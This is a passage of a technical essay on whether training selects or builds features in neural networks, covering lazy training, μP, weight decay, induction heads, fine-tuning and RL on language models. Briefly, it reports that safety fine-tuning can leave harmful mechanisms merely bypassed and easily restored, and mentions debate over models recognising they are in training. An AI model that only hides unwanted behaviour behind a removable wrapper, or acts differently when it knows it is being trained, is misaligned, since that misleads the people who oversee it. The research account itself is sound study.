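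Colour, shape and texture could all be read from the random networks at well above chance. Colour was the easiest to read, with perfect accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, followed by shape and then texture. These differences rule out the explanation that a layer with many neurons contains directions that fit almost any labels, since that would have made all three properties equally readable.

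Compared with the random network, training on one property made that property easier to decode and the other two harder, though those two could still be decoded above chance.

Hermann and Lampinen then made two properties equally informative, for example by giving every triangle the same colour. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the random networks. In AlexNet, shape became less readable than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

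This looks like selection from a repertoire, with competition between the candidates. Colour was ahead at the start and won, while shape became less readable than it had been. But properties unrelated to the label, which were not competing to predict it, also became less readable, so disuse may explain part of the loss. The kitten experiments needed animals raised in darkness to separate competition from disuse. The comparable condition here is a network trained on a label that depends on neither colour nor shape, and when the label was texture, both became less readable. Competition probably adds to the effect, but it isn't the only cause.

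The order at the start is also weak evidence that training selects existing features. Colour may be easy both to read from random weights and to build because a network needs little computation to get it from the pixels. Two different architectures with different random weights gave the same order, so the particular draw of weights didn't matter much.

A further experiment, with lists of 32 zeros and ones as inputs, distinguishes better between the two explanations. One half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and the other half a hard one, which needs an XOR. The network relied on the easy feature when that feature predicted the label 80% of the time, even though the hard feature did so 90% of the time. The easy feature could be read from the network even when it was useless, but the hard feature could be read reliably only if the network was using it,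 which suggests that training built the hard feature when it was needed.

### Where frozen features do as well or better

Learned features are sometimes worse than random ones. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, 2022) reports that feature learning helps modern architectures classify images but hurts fully connected networks on the same data. Petrini proposes that this happens because feature learning produces sparser representations, which rely on fewer directions of the input. Sparsity helps if only a few directions matter, but if the right answer varies smoothly in many directions, it makes the network's output too uneven. The diagonal network showed the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

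This adds a second explanation to the noise that Lee and colleagues found. Noise can explain why nearly lazy networks did worse than their frozen-feature versions, and sparsity can explain why learning features made other networks worse. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* states more generally that feature learning helps most when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task.

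*Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that an infinitely wide network doesn't need feature learning. Suppose that 1% of the neurons in a layer detect snouts, and that training would turn other neurons into snout detectors until there were 2%. Doubling the output weights of the original 1% has the same effect on the output. In an infinite layer every possible neuron already exists, so changing the output weights can reproduce the effect of any change to the layers below. If such networks also learned this way, selection alone would explain their learning.

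The theorem shows only that suitable output weights exist. Sernau argues that gradient descent can find them, because it stops only where no small change to the output weights reduces the loss. But many settings of the output weights fit the training examples, and the one that lazy training finds can do badly on new inputs at any width, as it does for sparse parity.

Sernau's experiment used a small text transformer, not an image classifier. Standard kernels did worse than a network of the same width with frozen features, so the lack of feature learning could not explain their whole deficit against fully trained networks. Most networks are trained with Adam, which adapts the size of each step to recent gradients, whereas standard kernels imitate plain gradient descent. A kernel that imitated a variant of Adam closed the gap with the frozen-feature network. Sernau left for future work whether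 such kernels catch up with fully trained networks as width grows. This difference in optimizers doesn't affect the learning curves of Vyas and colleagues, who used the same optimizer for the network and the kernels.

Göring and colleagues question what kernel movement can tell us. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with randomly shuffled labels. The kernel moved about as far in both cases. Training therefore changed the features even when the network could only memorize the labels and learned nothing that would help with new images.

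They then tried targets such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new input. With enough examples, the kernel moved further for true labels than for shuffled ones. But when they multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference disappeared, while the error on new inputs barely changed. Large kernel movement therefore shows that training changed the features, but not that the new features are good.

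Göring and colleagues describe feature learning as "decoupled" from generalization, but this applies only to how much the features change. On the same targets, ordinary networks trained on more than about 1,000 examples outperformed their own kernels by orders of magnitude, which they could not have done with their initial features.

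## Pretraining a large language model

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training a large language model. The network starts from random weights and learns to predict text, which developers split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Gradient descent raises the probability that the network gives to the token that comes next in the text.

For image classifiers, researchers could train a frozen-feature version of a network and compare it with the ordinary one. A frozen-feature version of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) would cost at least as much to train as the model itself, and would probably be much worse. The evidence about frontier models is therefore mostly indirect. It favours feature learning, but is weaker for the last part of pretraining.

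### What happens as a network gets wider

Language models have grown partly by getting wider, and the theory of lazy training suggests that this could be a problem. If each neuron in a layer of m neurons has to move only about 1/√m, a model with thousands of neurons per layer should hardly change its features, and wider models should change them even less.

Whether this happens depends on how the programmer scales the network. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a broad class of scaling rules. Each rule sets a multiplier on the weights of every layer, the spread of the random starting weights, and the learning rate, all as powers of the width. Under some rules the activations or outputs grow without bound as the network widens, and under others training doesn't change the network's function in the infinite-width limit. They proved that every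 other rule in the class leads to exactly one of two limits. Either training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the network widens, or training becomes gradient descent with a fixed kernel, as in the lazy regime. Networks of finite width can still fall in between.

A tiny network shows how the two limits arise. It has a single input equal to 1, m hidden neurons and no nonlinear function. Neuron i has an input weight bᵢ, which is also its activation, and an output weight aᵢ. All weights start at random with a standard deviation of 1. Let K be the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² over the neurons, which starts at 2, and let e be the error. If the output is the sum of all aᵢbᵢ divided by √m, then K is the tangent kernel, and per unit of time

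change in f = −eK, change in K = −4ef/m

If the programmer divides by m instead, and makes the learning rate m times as large to compensate, the equations become

change in f = −eK, change in K = −4ef

The width has dropped out. Suppose that the output starts at 0 and has to reach 1. Solving the equations gives these changes:

| Width | Typical change in an activation, dividing by √m | Growth of K, dividing by √m | Typical change in an activation, dividing by m | Growth of K, dividing by m |
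|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.47 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005% | 0.47 | 41% |

With division by √m, the change in each activation shrinks tenfold from width 100 to width 10,000, while with division by m it stays the same at any width. Yang and Hu derive the same scalings, 1/√m and constant respectively, for nonlinear networks.

### Maximal update parametrization

Most networks use neither of these rules. In the *standard parametrization*, the default in common software, the output weights of a network of width n start at about 1/√n in size, and all layers share one learning rate η. A gradient step changes each of the n output weights by about η times its input activation, which is about 1. Each weight change is multiplied by that activation again, and the n contributions together change the output by about η × n. To keep this change from growing with n, η has to shrink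 to about 1/n. The gradient reaches the hidden layers through the small output weights, so at this learning rate an activation in a middle layer changes by about η × n × 1/√n, which is 1/√n. This change shrinks as the network gets wider, so the hidden layers become lazy.

Yang and Hu's alternative, *maximal update parametrization* (μP), scales each layer separately so that every layer changes as much as it can without making training unstable. The scaling depends on the optimizer. Adam moves every weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. In a hidden layer of width n, coordinated changes to a neuron's n incoming weights therefore add up to about nη, so the layer's learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/n. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives a version for AdamW, the variant of Adam that most language models use. In this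 version, doubling the width halves the hidden layers' learning rate and starting variance, halves the output layer's contribution, and leaves the first layer's learning rate unchanged.

*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division between lazy and feature-learning limits to Adam and other adaptive optimizers. The lazy limit becomes slightly more general because the update is no longer linear in the error, but the network still doesn't learn features.

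The lazy network failed Yang and Hu's word-analogy test. The infinitely wide network under μP did better than networks of finite width, which approached its performance as they grew wider. When they plotted the representations of American cities and states, the feature-learning network had separated the cities from the states, while the lazy network's arrangement was essentially random.

In the feature-learning limit, the network's output is exactly zero at the start, and the function it computes after any number of steps does not depend on the random draw of initial weights. Individual neurons still differ from one draw to the next. Selection from a lucky draw can therefore explain why one neuron rather than another ended up with a feature, but not why the network has that feature. The same was true of the frequencies in modular addition.

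The theorem doesn't fully describe pretraining. Yang and Hu classify the rules for plain fully connected networks, and they keep the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas real pretraining runs have many more steps than a layer has neurons.

### What the success of pretraining implies

If language models were lazy, pretraining would be nearly pointless for uses that need a new output layer, as the arithmetic on wide networks implied. Yang and Hu prove that in the kernel limit pretraining gives no benefit for these uses, even if the developer then trains the whole network or replaces the output layer with a new deep network.

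Pretraining does help in such cases. Yang and Hu give the example of BERT, an early language model that other researchers adapted to many tasks by replacing its output layer. Chatbot developers often do something similar when they build a reward model, which scores answers, by putting a new output layer on a pretrained language model. If the pretrained layers had kept their random features, pretraining would give no advantage. This advantage is probably the best evidence of feature learning that covers closed models, since observing it requires no access to their weights.

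The argument doesn't cover every use, because the theorem requires a new output layer. When a developer keeps the old one, as in most fine-tuning of chatbots, a lazy network starts from its old outputs, which can help. Yang and Hu tested such a case, where a network had to learn new handwritten characters from a few examples. The infinitely wide lazy network still did far worse than the infinitely wide feature-learning one.

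Networks with the standard parametrization can learn features even though their infinite-width limit is lazy. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that this is because practical networks have finite width and usually train with larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows. The limit describes what would happen if developers kept widening the network and lowered the learning rate as the theory requires, so a network of width 8,000 may not behave that way.

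### What developers disclose

Developers adopt μP mainly to save money. A good learning rate is expensive to find on a large model, because each attempt is a long training run. If features change at the same rate at every width, the best learning rate for a small model should also be the best for a large one. According to *Tensor Programs V* (2022), this works for settings such as the learning rate but not for those that control overfitting, because their best values also depend on the size of the dataset. A guide from the research group EleutherAI describes the best-known early success, in which settings found on a model with 40 million parameters (the adjustable numbers) worked for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which performed nearly as well as the original 13-billion-parameter one. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the best learning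 rate could carry over to a model about 4,000 times as large, with about 10 billion parameters.

Several developers have said that they use μP or something like it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) collects such cases, and the documentation of *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) and Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) give some details.

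| Model | What is public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT (2023) | Searched 200 random settings on a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the best to models of 111 million to 2.7 billion with μP | *Cerebras-GPT* |
| Falcon-H1 and Command A (2025) | Use a variant of μP | Kosson and colleagues |
| LongCat-Flash (2025) | Transferred each layer's starting variance and learning rate from a model one-eighth as wide, keeping the standard parametrization | *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* |
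| Llama 4 (2025) | An internal method, MetaP, sets learning rates and starting scales for each layer; no formula | Meta |
| Grok-2 | Configuration files suggest μP | Kosson and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (2023) | The report's references include a central μP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote | Kosson and colleagues |

The LongCat-Flash entry counts as an equivalent rule. Kosson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the standard parametrization, with a suitably scaled learning rate for each layer, transfers learning rates as well as full μP or better.

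The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Meta found that its settings carried over between models of different width, depth and batch size, and between training runs of different length. An equivalent rule would achieve this, but nobody outside Meta can check that MetaP works in the same way. OpenAI's citation of the method in a reference list shows only that its staff knew about it. Closed laboratories publish little about how they set up pretraining, so hints like these may be the only evidence available for their current models.

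The rule is also far from universally used. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (October 2026) still describes the standard parametrization as dominant in practice. But researchers have extended μP to optimizers and architectures that large open models use. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives a version for a variant of the Muon optimizer that developers have used to pretrain models with up to a trillion parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) derives one for models that send each token through only some of their parts.

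The disclosed rule is meant to keep the rate of feature change the same as the model grows, so if the small model learns features, the large one should too. This inference depends on the rule working as intended, and Kosson and colleagues found that it doesn't for most of pretraining.

### Why the rule breaks down early in training

Kosson and colleagues trained language models with the design of LLaMA, an earlier family of Meta models. The largest had about a billion parameters. The researchers compared the percentage by which a training step changes a layer's weights with the percentage by which it changes the layer's output. The *alignment ratio* is the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in weights.

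This ratio should be large at the start of training. Random weights have no relation to the inputs, so they produce small outputs for their size. An update consists of the inputs multiplied by error signals, so it has a much larger effect for its size. In theory the ratio is about √C for a layer with C inputs, or about 45 when C is 2,048. Changing the weights by 0.1% then changes the output by about 4.5%. Because the ratio grows with width, μP makes updates smaller in wider networks.

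In the experiments the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width, so changing the weights by 0.1% changed the output by only about 0.1%. Kosson and colleagues attribute this partly to batch size. Each update averages over all the tokens in a batch. A token's own contribution to the update is perfectly aligned with its input. Any other token's contribution affects the first token's output about √C times less, because two unrelated inputs hardly overlap. With B tokens in a batch, the combined effect of the others is about √(B/C) times as large as the token's own. B was 1,048,576, so at C = 2,048 the others' effect was about 23 times as large. The estimate assumes that different tokens change the weights in unrelated directions. Early in training the directions are similar, so the theory holds at first.

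Once the ratio is the same at every width, wider networks no longer need smaller updates. With weight decay in its usual form, μP still shrank their updates, and late in training the features of wide networks changed much less per step than those of narrow ones. This moved wide networks back towards the lazy regime, which μP was meant to prevent.

The remedy is to raise the weight decay as the learning rate falls, so that their product stays constant. Weight decay shrinks the weights until it balances the growth from the updates. After that, the percentage change in the weights per step depends only on that product. With this adjustment, features changed at about the same rate in wide and narrow networks throughout training, and good learning rates transferred well. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also reports that learning rates transfer mainly in the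 early stages unless developers adjust the weight decay.

### How much of the random network survives

Weight decay has another effect, which bears directly on whether a trained model is a selection from its random start. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight decay, then after t steps the weights are

(1 − ηλ)ᵗ × starting weights + the sum of all updates, each shrunk by the decay since it was made

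Kosson and colleagues use this formula to explain why the starting weights soon stop mattering for the alignment ratio. It also gives a rough estimate of how much of the random network is left at the end of training. With values from their experiments, a run of 20 billion tokens in batches of 1,048,576 takes about 19,000 steps. The learning rate rises to 0.004 over the first tenth of training and then falls steadily to zero, and the weight decay is 0.1.

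| Weights as they stood | Share left at the end of training |
|---|---|
| At random initialization | 2% |
| Halfway through | 35% |
| After 80% of training | 84% |
| After 90% of training | 96% |

Nearly everything in a large language model's weights after pretraining comes from updates, whereas a lazy network's final weights are its random initial weights plus a small correction.

The random starting weights can affect the whole run even after their original values have faded, because the first updates depend on them and each later update depends on the earlier ones. Features may also last longer than the original weights, since training can keep rebuilding a useful feature while decay shrinks its weights. Training doesn't rebuild a feature that no longer reduces the loss. At the highest learning rate in this example, that feature's weights would halve about every 1,700 steps, so it would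 be lost through disuse rather than competition.

### Features that form during pretraining

Some researchers have looked directly at what forms during pretraining and when. The best-known example is the *induction head*, a kind of attention head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that, at each token, picks out certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. If a text mentions "Orla Fennick" and later "Orla" again, an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Orla" and raises the probability that "Fennick" comes next.

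This takes at least two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it, so that "Fennick" carries the mark "came after Orla". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to a token whose mark matches the current token. The two heads have to use the same code for the mark.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), followed language models of many sizes through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short window early in training. In the same window, a bump appeared in the loss curve and the models became much better at using text from far back in the input. Single-layer models, which cannot form induction heads because these depend on heads in two layers, showed no such change. In small models, Olsson and colleagues tested the link between induction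 heads and this improvement by switching heads off. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the changes happen together.

The random initial weights may well determine which heads fill this role, since some will happen to attend to the previous token slightly more than others. But the models all started from different random weights, and induction heads formed at every model size with enough layers. The models had two causes in common: training text full of repeated names and phrases, and an architecture that can copy them.

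*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland et al., 2024) divided the training of a two-layer transformer with about three million weights into stages. It used the local learning coefficient, which also appeared in the work on grokking and measures how many nearby weight settings do almost equally well. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer common phrases. It then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and finally induction heads. This order fits the mechanism, because an induction head relies on previous-token heads to mark each position with the token before it. The explanation is developmental in the strict sense that the later structure needs the earlier one to exist.

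*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studies a small model of the same kind with a different method. It measures how strongly each part of the network responds to small changes in the training text, and maps the results at successive points in training. The maps show the induction circuit as it forms, along with a structure nobody had been looking for, which keeps track of runs of spaces. They show where structure appears, but establishing what each region does would take further experiments.

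Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked far more features at once. They used models from the Pythia family, for which EleutherAI released many saved copies, or *checkpoints*, from each training run. They fit one shared dictionary of features to the activations of many checkpoints, with a separate set of directions for each checkpoint that shows how strongly each feature is present. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones tended to come later. Before that point, the models mainly learned simple statistics, such as how common each token is. They also traced how individual features contributed to the models' performance.

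### What a random transformer looks like under the same methods

Dictionary methods can find interpretable features in a network that has learned nothing, so they need an untrained network as a control. One such method, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers then interpret what each entry responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025), a language model did this by describing an entry from examples and then predicting where else the entry would be active. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers, across layers and model sizes.

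Every token enters a transformer as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without erasing them. A dictionary with enough entries can therefore recover "this token is *Paris*" from an untrained transformer, and the description will be accurate. The feature is there before training only because it was in the input. Similarly, colour and shape were readable from the start in the random image networks.

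A readable feature in a trained model is therefore not evidence that training built it. The random-network control does much less to undermine findings about how features change during training, because a random network has the same features at every step and cannot reproduce a result in which most features appear around one point in training. Tests of behaviour are also less vulnerable to this control. For example, researchers can test for induction heads by feeding the model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking whether the probability of the right token jumps the second time, which a random transformer has no means of producing. The more a feature depends on meaning rather than on the identity of a single token, the less likely a random network is to have it.

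### Is late pretraining nearly lazy?

For image classifiers, reweighting the features was enough from some point between 15% and 45% of the way through training. Language models might also form their features early and then mostly reweight them for the rest of a very long run.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that training becomes lazy later on. The alignment ratio falls soon after the start, so a given change in the weights alters the features far less than it did at first. The learning rate usually falls as well. In the worked example, the last tenth of training leaves 96% of the existing weights in place, and a first-order expansion taken at the start of that tenth might describe the rest of training well.

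But there are good reasons to doubt that this holds for most of the run. In the same example, only about a third of the weights from the halfway point survive, so a long stretch in the middle is not lazy in its weights, even if some features persist. Small changes can also add up to a large one. If each of 10,000 steps changes a layer's output by 0.1% in unrelated directions, the total change is about 10%, and it is much larger if the directions are even slightly aligned. Ge and colleagues also found that complex features form late.

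A language model trains mostly on new text until the end, whereas an image classifier trains on the same photographs hundreds of times and may learn most of what it can from them in the first few passes. A language model can't form a feature for a rare subject until it has trained on enough text about it.

A direct test would repeat Fort and colleagues' experiment, restarting the first-order expansion from a checkpoint late in pretraining, which is feasible with a small open model. The result would probably depend on the training settings, because Kosson and colleagues found that the choice of weight decay alone can determine whether a wide model's features keep changing late in training.

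### From small open models to frontier ones

Of these findings, the ones about the start of pretraining carry over best to frontier models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers*, models of different sizes had the same loss curve early in training when the researchers followed the scaling rules, but later the curves separated and the larger models reached a lower loss. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in models of every size they tested, provided the models have enough layers, so it would be surprising if frontier models lacked them.

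Conclusions about the later part of pretraining rely more on extrapolation. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whereas Meta pretrained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion. Smaller models cannot show what a larger model learns after its loss curve separates from theirs. Very small models can also be too narrow. According to Lavie and colleagues, transfer works only if the small model is already close to its infinite-width behaviour, and a width of about 500 is often enough.

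A closed laboratory's models could stop forming features earlier or later than any open model if the laboratory uses a different optimizer or schedule. Kosson and colleagues studied AdamW and expect that Muon, which changes whole weight matrices at once, could keep the effect of updates steadier throughout training.

We can therefore only infer that frontier models learn features in pretraining, but the inference is strong, because pretrained layers could not be as useful as they are if their features were random. Researchers know in some detail which features form, and when, only for models that are small or several years old. None of these studies shows when the mechanisms that Hubinger and Wheaton disagree about form, such as a model's understanding that it is in training. Developers could look for these mechanisms in their own checkpoints, which outsiders don't have.

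## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a pretrained model

If a language model forms most of its features in pretraining, later training starts from a rich set of features instead of random ones. Developers then train the pretrained model, or *base model*, in two ways. In *fine-tuning*, they train it on examples of the outputs they want. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Much of this *post-training* could consist of selecting existing features, even if pretraining builds them.

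### A fixed kernel at the pretrained weights

The tangent kernel depends on the weights at which we compute it. At pretrained weights, unlike at random ones, the tangent features reflect what pretraining learned, so a network that only reweights them might still do well on a new task. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning works this way (*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2022).

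They used RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with only 16 or 64 training examples per class. To classify a film review, the model fills the gap in "It was ___" after the review, and its answer is whichever of "great" and "terrible" scores higher. The model therefore keeps its old output layer. Fine-tuning counted as lazy if it passed three tests:

- The fixed kernel reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.
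- The first-order expansion around the pretrained weights recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel changes by less than a set amount during fine-tuning.

By Malladi and colleagues' count, the fixed kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning passed all three tests on eight. With 64 examples per class, the kernel scored 89.2% on film reviews and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On sorting questions by type, the kernel scored 77.8% and fine-tuning scored 93.2%. They suggest that the kernel did worse on the questions because of the prompt's wording, which connected the blank to the question with only a colon.

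The lazy criterion of Chizat and colleagues helps to explain these results. Training is lazy when the starting output is close to the target, and a pretrained model that already tends to write "great" after a good review starts close to it. Malladi and colleagues prove that if wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving a task before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning on that task becomes lazy as the width grows. A new output layer removes this advantage, and with one, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points.

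The tests are lenient, and Malladi and colleagues say they set the thresholds by hand. The limit on kernel change was an average relative distance of 2, which is the distance produced by tripling every entry. They also studied a single model on small datasets. A chatbot's post-training uses far more data and requires longer outputs, so these results make lazy fine-tuning plausible for small adjustments but provide little evidence about large ones.

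### How pretraining sets the regime of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a pretrained network isn't always lazy. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* derives which regime fine-tuning enters for a diagonal linear network, where each input has its own coefficient. After learning one task, the network keeps its first-layer weights, but its output weights are reset before it learns a second task.

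In the earlier analysis of this network by Woodworth and colleagues, one number, the starting weight α, determined whether training spread its changes over many inputs or concentrated them on a few. After pretraining, each input has its own effective α. If the output weights restart at zero, the paper's formula amounts to

α² = ½ c (1 + λ) (1 + √(1 + (β/c)²))

Here β is the input's coefficient after pretraining, and c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The *relative scale* λ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the output weights started out larger than the first-layer weights.

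Suppose that pretraining gave one input a coefficient of 1 and another a coefficient of 0, and that the new task could use either. Among the solutions that fit the new data, fine-tuning reaches the one with the lowest total cost. The formula gives these costs for relying on the unused input with a coefficient of 1:

| Overall scale c | Relative scale λ | Cost of the unused input, relative to the used one |
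|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 13 times |
| 0.001 | −0.99 | 2.4 times |
| 100 | 0 | The same |

With small, balanced starting weights, fine-tuning is strongly biased toward the inputs that pretraining used, but spreads its changes over them. With λ near −1, this bias is weaker, and fine-tuning concentrates on few inputs whether or not pretraining used them. With large starting weights, there is no bias because pretraining hardly moved the weights, even though it learned its own task perfectly. The paper proves that no setting gives both the strongest reuse and the strongest concentration. An intermediate setting does best when the new task needs only some of the inputs that pretraining used.

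In this model, the relative scale does not affect which solution pretraining reaches, but it changes what fine-tuning learns. Two networks that behave identically after pretraining can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning data, so testing a base model's behaviour does not fully reveal its repertoire.

The same paper trained an image network on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of the two. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, although the ranking of individual scales was not always consistent. After fine-tuning, the final layer's activations occupied fewer dimensions, mostly ones the pretrained network already used, which looks like selection among features from pretraining.

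### Old mechanisms under new behaviour

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looked inside small transformers to see what fine-tuning changed. They could control the models' abilities, and they compiled some of the models from known programs. Fine-tuning usually left an ability in place and added a small change on top, which they call a *wrapper*, that made the ability seem to be gone. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task that needed the ability, the ability came back within a few steps.

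Larger models show a similar pattern. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language and found that the model still had the parts that promote toxic words but had learned to bypass them. A simple intervention reversed the effect of the training. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model were better than the original at tracking which object is in which box, but used largely the same circuit.

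When a capability returns after a few training steps, that is good evidence that its mechanism survived, because building it took much longer the first time. But a wrapper keeps the old mechanism's form and adds something new, however small, that controls when the mechanism takes effect, so it is not quite selection among features. In the bookkeeping formula, most of the change comes from reweighting the old features, but a little comes from a feature that pretraining did not provide.

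Fine-tuning can also add a good deal when the examples contain something the model lacks. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a model fine-tuned on long worked solutions from a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model solved more mathematics problems than its base model, even when both had many tries at each problem. They had not found this advantage with reinforcement learning.

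### How rewards change probabilities

Developers train models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check. In *GRPO*, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The update then uses

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies these zero advantages as the main reason why reinforcement learning struggles to extend what a model can do. The model needs to learn from the problems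 it never solves, but they contribute nothing to the update.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is closer to natural selection than the other kinds of training discussed so far. Pretraining draws its random initial weights once, but RL samples new answers at every step. The reward favours some of them, and the update changes which answers the model is likely to produce next. Answers to the same problem also compete, because their probabilities add up to 1.

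A simple model shows how much the starting probability matters. Suppose that each possible answer has its own adjustable score, that exactly one answer is right, and that its probability p is small. Following the gradient of the expected reward, the score of the right answer rises at a rate of about p, since the model has to produce the answer before the reward can strengthen it. A rise in the score increases p by about p times as much, so

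change in p per unit of time ≈ p²

The relevant weights in the parity task of Barak and colleagues grew in the same way. Here the time an answer takes to become likely is about 1 divided by its starting probability, so an answer that starts at 2% takes about 50 units of time and one that starts at one in a billion takes about a billion. Real models share weights between answers, so training on one problem can help with another, but the time still depends strongly on the starting probability.

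Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models only for producing one exact line from a film, and they fine-tuned some models on the line beforehand to change its starting probability. The percentages below come from 10,000 samples per model.

| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
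| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned on the line | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on the line | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the line | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The fine-tuning rows are the most informative because they compare the same model from different starting points. Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the table, learned nothing when it started at 0.00% and became perfect when it started at 42.8%. Clay and colleagues write that the model starting at 0.48% "failed entirely", although their own figures show a twentyfold increase. Under the simple model, that run might have succeeded with several times more training.

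Clay and colleagues also tested random rewards, which earlier researchers had found can improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models. They reproduced this with 100 mathematics prompts but found little or no improvement when the model trained on 10,000 varied ones. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any gain must come from what the model could do already. The same treatment reduced another model, OLMo 3, from 86% to about 32% on a test of school mathematics. Clay and colleagues explain both results by saying that narrow training on random rewards makes a model more certain of the answers it already tends to give, which helps only if those answers are right.

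### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A model's score after one try at each problem, called *pass@1*, cannot show whether RL added an ability. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its tries. In 100 tries, it solves the problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If RL raises the single-try rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it is only doing more often what it could already do. *Pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries, gives a better idea of the range of problems it can solve.

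Yue and colleagues compared pass@k for base models and their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. In their most controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others of the same kind.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
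|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After RL, the model did much better when given one try per problem and slightly worse when given 256. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results. On a competition with 30 problems, the base model could solve 23, and a version trained with RL could solve 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of programming tasks, the RL-trained model could solve 20, and the base model could also solve 19 of them.

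I think 256 tries suits the question because training drew about 230 answers per problem, over 450 steps with 128 problems per step and eight answers to each. If the base model doesn't find a solution in 256 tries, RL probably wouldn't have found it during training, unless learning from other problems made it more likely. If such learning had been common, pass@256 on the new problems should have risen, but it fell.

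Some of the other evidence is weaker. The answers in the competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning for five of six problems the base model had solved and four of six the RL-trained model had solved. This check is useful, but the sample is small. Guessing is much harder when the answer is a program that has to pass a set of tests. On an easier set of 500 problems, most of the RL-trained models did as well as or slightly better than the base model, even with 256 tries.

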